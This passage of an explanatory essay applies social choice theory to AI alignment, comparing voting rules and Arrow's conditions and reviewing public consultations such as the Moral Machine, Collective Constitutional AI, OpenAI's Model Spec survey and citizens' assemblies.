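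This works only if the consequences stay within the group. Wojtowicz and colleagues say that alignment becomes a problem of social choice when a system's decisions affect more than one person. A user's preferred tone mostly affects that user. But when an employer adjusts a hiring tool, the results affect applicants, and when someone asks a chatbot to write abusive messages, someone else receives them.

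For shared decisions, Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximize total benefit while limiting the harm to any person or group. Suppose one way of running a system gives three people benefits of 10, 10 and −6, and another gives them 4, 4 and 1. The totals are 14 and 9, so a developer who looked only at totals would choose the first. If nobody may lose more than 2, the developer must choose the second. The limit protects a minority without giving it a veto over every change, though somebody must still decide how large a loss is acceptable.

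Conitzer and colleagues also warn that separate systems can divide people unnecessarily, and that some institutions can't use them. If the United States government adopts a system that affects all its citizens, it can't easily run one version for each political camp. Systems with different goals may also conflict when they interact. An assistant that bargains as hard as its owner likes could leave other owners with worse deals, and soon all the owners might want a common rule.

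Even truly personal settings leave some collective choices. Somebody has to choose the default, which applies to everyone who never changes the settings, and the limits on how users can adjust their chatbots. A company could let users choose between formal and casual language but not let them switch off warnings about suicide. The public could vote on the default and the limits, and each user could choose within them.

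### Who chooses the rule

If different decisions call for different properties, whoever classifies the decision may be able to choose the result. A developer who has seen the 23 ballots could give a respectable reason for picking A, B or C. The value of compromise would justify C. Independence of clones would justify either A or B, because instant runoff and ranked pairs both have that property but pick different winners.

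Fixing the rule before anyone votes helps only if the developer can't predict the ballots, and a small pilot survey may be enough to predict them. The developer should therefore also commit in advance to the list of alternatives, the weights, the tie-breaking method and any measure of similarity. Where possible, people outside the company should be able to challenge the classification, for example when a developer presents a moral question as a factual one.

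Disclosing voting rules, as Mishra proposes developers do, would make these choices visible. If a company also published anonymized ballots, outsiders could apply other rules and see how much the choice of rule mattered. There is little reason to suspect that the developer picked the rule to get the result if plurality, ranked pairs and the Borda count all select the same response, but the developer owes people an explanation of its choice if the results differ.

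In *Axiomatic Choice*, Abramowitz and Mattei (2025) separate demands about results from demands about procedures, and show why even an accurate report of the ballots and the winner may not be enough to check demands about procedures. Someone who wants the Borda winner to be chosen can check the ballots and the result, but someone who wants the group to use the Borda count also has to know who would have won with other ballots.

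Black's rule, named after Duncan Black, picks the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. For the 23 evaluators it picks C. A company that used it could say "we used the Borda count", and nobody could tell from these ballots that this was false. But if one evaluator who ranked the options CAB had ranked them CBA, Black's rule would have picked B, while the Borda count would have tied B and C. Abramowitz and Mattei call such a statement deceptive because it misrepresents what would have happened in other circumstances.

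People could vote on the properties instead of leaving them to the developer. In 2023, Marie Schmidtlein and Ulle Endriss proposed a method that puts a list of properties in order and uses the first one that settles the result for the ballots at hand. Abramowitz and Mattei found that the resulting procedure can lack the properties that people used to make the decisions. A group might start from the demand "use Copeland's rule if there is a Condorcet winner, and the Borda count if there isn't". Following it case by case amounts to using Black's rule, which is neither of the rules in the demand.

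Choosing whatever procedure most people accept has a similar problem. Abramowitz and Mattei prove that there may be no single rule that wins the most acceptance for every set of ballots. In an example adapted from theirs, three people have to decide how a chatbot handles a certain request. One accepts any decision that matches the majority of a user survey, another accepts only a fixed policy of refusing, and the third accepts only a fixed policy of answering. Whichever response most users want, two of the three would accept a policy of always giving it. But a company that switched between these policies to suit the survey would be following the survey, and only the first person would accept that.

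In 2005, Franz Dietrich suggested that each participant name a voting rule and that the group adopt the result that the most participants' rules produce. If nine of the 23 evaluators named the Borda count, seven named ranked pairs and seven named plurality, B would win by 14 to 9. The evaluators wouldn't have to agree on a rule, but they would have to accept Dietrich's method, which is itself a plurality vote among results.

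Any vote on voting rules risks a regress, as Gabriel feared, and the problem is worst when people already know the ballots. The evaluators would then treat a vote for instant runoff as a vote for A, a vote for ranked pairs as a vote for B, and a vote for the Borda count as a vote for C. Their rankings of the rules would match their rankings of the responses, so the majority cycle among the responses would recur among the rules.

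If they choose a rule for many future decisions, before they know the alternatives, they can't easily tell which rule will favor them. They have more reason to ask which mistakes they most want to avoid, and may find it easier to agree. Agreement isn't guaranteed, and in practice the regress usually has to end with a procedure that people already accept, such as a university's statutes or a country's laws. An AI company has no such procedure that its users have accepted, so it has a stronger duty to publish its rules early and let people contest them. It could start from a list of defaults like this one, and explain in public whenever it departs from them:

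| Decision | What matters most | What can go | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question of fact | Accuracy | Anonymity | Majority vote, weighted by known accuracy |
| A rule binding every user | Anonymity | Neutrality, after the first vote | Equal votes, with a larger majority for later changes |
| An open online vote | False-name-proofness | Unrestricted entry | Equal votes among verified people or a random sample |
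| A choice among generated responses | Independence of clones | Arrow's independence | Ranked pairs, or scores weighted for similarity |
| A matter that concerns one user | Personal choice | Weak Pareto | Individual settings within shared limits |

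## What public consultations on AI have done

Researchers and companies have asked large numbers of people how AI systems should behave. These consultations differ in who took part, what the alternatives were, how the organizers combined the answers, and whether any system changed as a result. Each one gave up at least one of Arrow's conditions, usually without the organizers presenting this as a choice.

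### The Moral Machine and averaged preferences

On the Moral Machine website, Edmond Awad and colleagues showed visitors two possible outcomes of an unavoidable self-driving car crash and asked which they preferred. In one scenario, the car could hit a barrier and kill several young passengers, or hit two elderly pedestrians. Millions of people around the world took part, according to *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023). Awad and colleagues published the results in 2018.

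In the same year, Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues built a voting system from the answers of 1.3 million visitors. They described each outcome by a list of features, $x$, and estimated a list of weights, $\theta_i$, for each person. A person's score for an outcome is $\theta_i \cdot x$, which multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. They then averaged everyone's weights, so that a car could choose the outcome with the highest score under:

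$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\theta_i$$

The averaged weights can rank any set of outcomes, including crashes that nobody has judged. The ranking is always complete and transitive, and it puts one outcome above another whenever everybody's weights do. Averaging violates unrestricted domain, because it allows only preferences that a weighted sum can represent. It also violates independence, because somebody whose weights strongly favor one outcome over another affects the ranking more than somebody whose weights favor it slightly, even though both rank the two outcomes the same way.

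Noothigattu and colleagues also proved that, under their statistical model, a large family of voting rules, including the Borda count and Copeland's rule, picks the same outcome. But the model treats society's choices as random variation around one set of average scores, which rules out majority cycles. The rules agree because of that assumption, so the theorem isn't evidence that the visitors' own preferences were free of cycles.

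Feffer and colleagues asked how a minority fares when a system averages weights. They imagined two groups whose members all think alike, with crashes that vary equally in every direction. Let $\alpha$ be the minority's share of the population and $\varphi$ the angle between the two groups' weights, which is 0 if they agree about everything and 180 degrees if they agree about nothing. The minority then wins this share of the disputed cases:

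$$\frac{1}{\varphi}\arctan\left(\frac{\alpha\sin\varphi}{1-\alpha+\alpha\cos\varphi}\right)$$

For a minority of 30 percent, the formula gives:

| Cases on which the groups disagree | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 33% | 28% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 67% | 21% |
| 83% | 13% |

The minority always gets less than its share, and the shortfall is largest when the groups disagree most. The majority can do even better by misreporting. Suppose 70 percent of the population cares only about the first of two features and the other 30 percent only about the second. If the majority reports a weight of about −0.43 on the second feature, it cancels the minority's weight and wins every dispute. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority also wins every dispute at any stable point, where neither group could gain by changing its report.

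Real visitors to the Moral Machine didn't form two uniform blocs or report weights directly, so these results describe what averaging can do, not what happened. The voting system was a research prototype, and no carmaker had to follow it. Some smaller projects have used ordinary voting rules. Feffer and colleagues note that in 2019, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues helped volunteers at a nonprofit build an algorithm from their own comparisons, which the researchers combined using the Borda count.

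### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that experiments with public participation in decisions about technology, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. The participants used Polis, an online tool where people agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements and can add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of about 34 each. They did not rank the statements, and voting on most of them would have taken a long time.

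Polis sorts people into groups with similar voting patterns, and here it found two. The organizers preferred statements that both groups supported. Their measure essentially multiplies the groups' rates of agreement, so strong support in one group can't make up for weak support in the other. Suppose one group contains 80 percent of the participants:

| Statement | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | All participants | Product |
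|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 80% | 88% | 0.72 |
| Y | 99% | 55% | 90% | 0.54 |

Y has more support overall, but X has the higher product. Ranking by the product protects the smaller group much better than averaging does, but it violates independence even if we restate the condition for votes of agreement, because the groups depend on how people voted on every statement. If people change their votes on unrelated statements, Polis may group them differently and reverse the ranking of X and Y.

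The organizers avoided the need for a collective ranking by keeping every statement that scored above a cut-off. They then merged similar ideas and rewrote the statements as instructions for comparing two responses, which produced the 75 principles. About half of the ideas overlapped with the constitution Anthropic had written itself. The public version emphasized objectivity and accessibility more.

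A rule that selects statements by consensus leaves out the questions on which people most need a decision. Because the groups disagreed, the constitution left out a statement that the AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities and another that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. It favors neither position, so the model's behavior on these questions depends on its other training and on how it interprets broader principles.

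Anthropic trained two models in the same way, one on the public constitution and one on Anthropic's own constitution. The models did about equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and people found them similarly helpful and harmless. The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, including disability and physical appearance. We can therefore attribute a measured change in a model to a public vote, though the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the voters' ideas from that of the organizers' editing.

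The exercise also had a small effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added a principle on disability rights from this research. But Anthropic kept control of the constitution. Askell and colleagues describe the current version as a statement of Anthropic's own intentions for Claude and the final authority on them.

### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

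OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2025 that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view, according to Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026). Calculating an average requires numbers on a common scale, and someone has to set the weights. OpenAI's 2025 consultation didn't calculate a weighted average.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. The survey was about the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, but participants didn't have to read it. Each saw between 5 and 20 prompts, chosen because people might disagree about the best answer, and ranked four responses to each. OpenAI had generated three of the four to cover a range of realistic opinions. Participants also explained their rankings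 and wrote criteria for a good answer.

OpenAI then gave the Model Spec to a reasoning model and had it rank the same responses. People agreed with this ranking about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The company tried two methods of turning disagreements into amendments. In one, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. In the other, a model proposed changes and kept those that brought its ranking closer to the participants'. The researcher noticed that participants wanted the chatbot to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this.

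If we count agreement pair by pair, the automated method, like the Kemeny rule, aims to contradict as few preferences as possible. Both give up independence, but the automated method can reach only rankings that some version of the Model Spec would produce. The method produced only proposals, and OpenAI's internal reviewers made the decisions, weighing the public's preferences against safety policy, product plans and risks that the survey didn't measure. They didn't have to adopt a change even if every participant wanted it, so the whole process didn't guarantee even weak Pareto.

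OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of the results, lists one change that OpenAI adopted and two that it did not:

| Proposal | Decision |
|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is allowed on any political topic | Adopted |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted, because of the risk of mass individual targeting |
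| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred for more research and product work |

The version of the Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) published in October contains the new political wording, which clarifies an existing rule. The two proposed changes that were not adopted would each have loosened a restriction. The spec still forbids content designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or groups, and it still restricts erotica while the company explores ways to allow it for adults.

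OpenAI had a reasonable argument for not simply following the rankings, since a participant who likes a persuasive letter to one voter may not have thought about a campaign that sends a different letter to each of ten million. But OpenAI could have explained that risk to the participants and asked them again. It acknowledges that it didn't check its final proposals with them, and that the process may not have enough legitimacy with so many automated steps.

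### Slates that represent everyone

Consultations can also look for a small set of statements that together represent the whole population, rather than statements that everybody accepts. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) does this with a language model that writes new statements and predicts how each participant would rate them. The alternatives are therefore all the statements the model could write, not a list fixed in advance.

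Suppose five statements must represent 100 people. The method assigns 20 people to each statement. The slate is unfair if at least 20 people would all rate some other statement, say, 6 or higher, while each rates their assigned statement below 6. The guarantee, called balanced justified representation, rules this out for every rating level.

A simple procedure achieves it. The model first finds the statement with the highest 20th-highest rating and assigns it to the 20 people who like it most. It then removes those people and repeats the search among the other 80, and so on. To see why this works, suppose that 20 people all rate some statement at least 6, but each was assigned one they rate lower. Just before the procedure removed the first of them, all 20 were still available, so the model could have chosen their statement. The statement it did choose must therefore have had a 20th-highest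 rating of at least 6. This means the person removed rates their assigned statement at least 6, which contradicts the assumption.

This guarantee doesn't require a collective ranking, but it does require ratings that mean roughly the same thing for different people, which is information Arrow excluded. It also depends on how well the language model makes predictions and finds the best statement. In a sequel, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) prove guarantees that allow for imperfect answers from the model and a limit on the slate's total length. They also built PROSE, a system that produces such slates.

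An early pilot asked Americans how far chatbots should adapt to their users and produced five statements. In a separate sample, 93 of 100 participants said that one of the statements represented them mostly or perfectly. A later pilot dealt with abortion, where consensus is much harder to find. Three of its five statements were clearly pro-choice and one was clearly pro-life, and 84 of 100 people felt excellently or exceptionally represented. The Polis method would probably have rejected most of these statements because they divide people.

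The researchers also looked for groups who would have preferred a statement from a competing slate. *Generative Social Choice* reports that one of the most dissatisfied groups for a baseline slate had nine people, all of whom would have rated another statement at least 6. Showing that the baseline was unfair would have required a group of 20, so the pilot gives only modest evidence that the new method represents people better. Neither pilot changed an AI system, and a developer given the five statements about chatbots would still have had to choose a default.

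### Interviews and private meetings in 2026

In the largest exercise of 2026, Anthropic invited users of its Claude chatbot to describe how they use AI, what they hope for and what they fear, without holding a vote. Nearly 81,000 took part, according to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, which says the company uses findings from such research to change Claude's behavior. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) adds that participants came from 159 countries and that many wanted more time for life outside work.

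Interviews like these can reveal problems that survey designers wouldn't have thought to ask about. But participants weren't given a list of alternatives, so their answers don't show what they would give up to get what they want. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to the interviews themselves, though it could apply when Anthropic's staff use them to choose between policies, which happens inside the company.

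Anthropic has also sought expert advice. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes talks with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026) reports that dozens of religious scholars attended private meetings under nondisclosure agreements, and that Anthropic required key parts of many conversations to stay confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell which advice the company took, or whether choosing other traditions would have produced different advice. An anthropologist quoted by Fortune warns that using religion to teach AI morality can favor some traditions and distort others.

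Governments made important decisions about AI in 2026 without a public vote. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that leaders of AI companies signed in September. Austin cites polls in which 57 percent of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation and 63 percent wanted a pause in AI development and data center construction.

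### Citizens' assemblies

Frazier (2026) points out in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only a broad indication of what people think of different proposals. In a citizens' assembly, by contrast, members hear from experts, discuss the issue over several days and write recommendations. Organizers choose the members by lot, usually adjusting the draw so that the group resembles the population in characteristics such as age, sex and region.

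Tang had already used a version of this method in government. In 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry sent text messages to randomly chosen phone numbers and brought about 450 people together online to discuss fraudulent advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate celebrities. Later that year, the legislature passed a law requiring platforms to verify who was paying for advertisements. The participants' recommendations were advisory, but the ministry that requested them could also draft legislation.

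In 2026, Landemore and Tang proposed a global assembly. They compare the race to build more powerful AI to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each is tempted to settle for a hare if the others seem likely to leave. Each AI company and government might accept a slower pace if it could trust its rivals to do the same. They argue that such trust requires verification and a witness everyone finds credible. Because evaluators who work with the companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds can't fully reassure a rival, Landemore and Tang want the assembly to be independent of companies and governments.

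Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to make community assemblies and global deliberation part of international AI governance. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, and the Global Citizens' Assembly. In July the campaign published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In September, while still working out how to run community assemblies, it held workshops in San Francisco, Washington and online to design a toolkit for them.

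An assembly changes the problem Arrow studied, because its members can rewrite the alternatives. If A is too cautious and B too permissive, they can draft D. They may also change their minds, and discussion sometimes brings their preferences closer to a shared scale. They then usually vote for or against each recommendation, and a vote between two alternatives can't produce a cycle. This gives much of the power to whoever drafts the recommendations and decides which go to a vote. Separate votes can also approve incompatible recommendations, unless members also vote on the final package.

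Many assemblies require a large majority, which makes their recommendations more persuasive but leaves close disputes unresolved. If members split like the 23 evaluators and needed 80 percent to recommend one response over another, they would recommend nothing, because the largest majority is 65 percent.

Random selection can produce an assembly whose majority differs from the public's. Suppose the whole public divides like the 23 evaluators, with 52 percent preferring A to B. If organizers drew assemblies of 101 people at random, about a third of the assemblies would have a majority for B before deliberation began. With 1,001 members, this would happen about 8 percent of the time. An assembly is therefore a poor way to settle a close vote. Its recommendations carry more weight when members can support them with reasons that people outside the assembly also accept.

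### What limited these exercises

The exercises gave participants very different amounts of control over the question and the result:

| Exercise | Participants | Who wrote the alternatives | Who decided what to do with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine | Millions of website visitors | Researchers | No one had to act on it |
| Collective Constitutional AI | About 1,000 Americans | Mostly participants, with editing by the organizers | Anthropic |
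| OpenAI's survey | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Abortion slate | 100 Americans in the final test | A language model, using earlier participants' views | No one had to act on it |
| Claude interviews | Nearly 81,000 Claude users | No fixed alternatives | Anthropic |

Organizers can estimate a population's views to within about three percentage points from a random sample of a thousand people. The exclusion of some groups is a more serious problem than sample size. Collective Constitutional AI included only Americans, although people elsewhere use Claude. OpenAI required participants to read English. The Claude interviews had 80 times as many participants as either, but included only people who already used Claude, leaving out those who avoid it or are affected only by other people's use.

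The organizers also made choices that the votes did not determine, and these mattered at least as much as any formula. OpenAI selected the prompts and acknowledges that this shaped the feedback. Anthropic and its partner set the cut-off for consensus. A lower cut-off would have let more divisive principles into the constitution, and a higher one would have made it shorter and blander.

The companies also had no duty to act on what they heard. Bachmann and colleagues discuss the Democracy Levels Framework, which grades participation from minimal consultation to substantive collective control. OpenAI's survey belongs near the bottom of such a scale, since the company could decline any proposal. Collective Constitutional AI went further for one experimental model, which Anthropic trained on the public's principles, but the public had no authority over later versions of Claude. Companies could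 promise more and still keep some safeguards. For example, they could agree to adopt any recommendation with 80 percent support unless they publish their reasons for refusing and let the participants reply. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in collective alignment, but that investment does not oblige it to adopt the public's recommendations or explain its refusals.

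None of these organizers reported a majority cycle, or a conflict between voting rules, as the reason they couldn't act on public input. That counts against the idea that Arrow's theorem keeps the public from influencing AI. But it is only weak evidence that there were no cycles, because most of the exercises couldn't have revealed one. The Moral Machine's voting model ruled out cycles by assumption, Polis collected votes on one statement at a time, and the interviews had no ballots.

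OpenAI's survey is the exception, because participants ranked four responses to the same prompt. The average agreement of 80 percent doesn't rule out cycles. If three responses form a majority cycle, no ranking of those three can match more than two thirds of people's pairwise judgments. But if everyone agrees that the fourth response is the worst, a ranking of all four could match up to five sixths of the judgments (83 percent) despite the cycle. OpenAI lists disagreement among participants as a limitation and says that no single default will satisfy everyone, but doesn't mention cycles. It has published the data, so researchers could count the cycles for every prompt that enough people ranked, and check how often plurality, the Borda count and ranked pairs would have chosen different responses.
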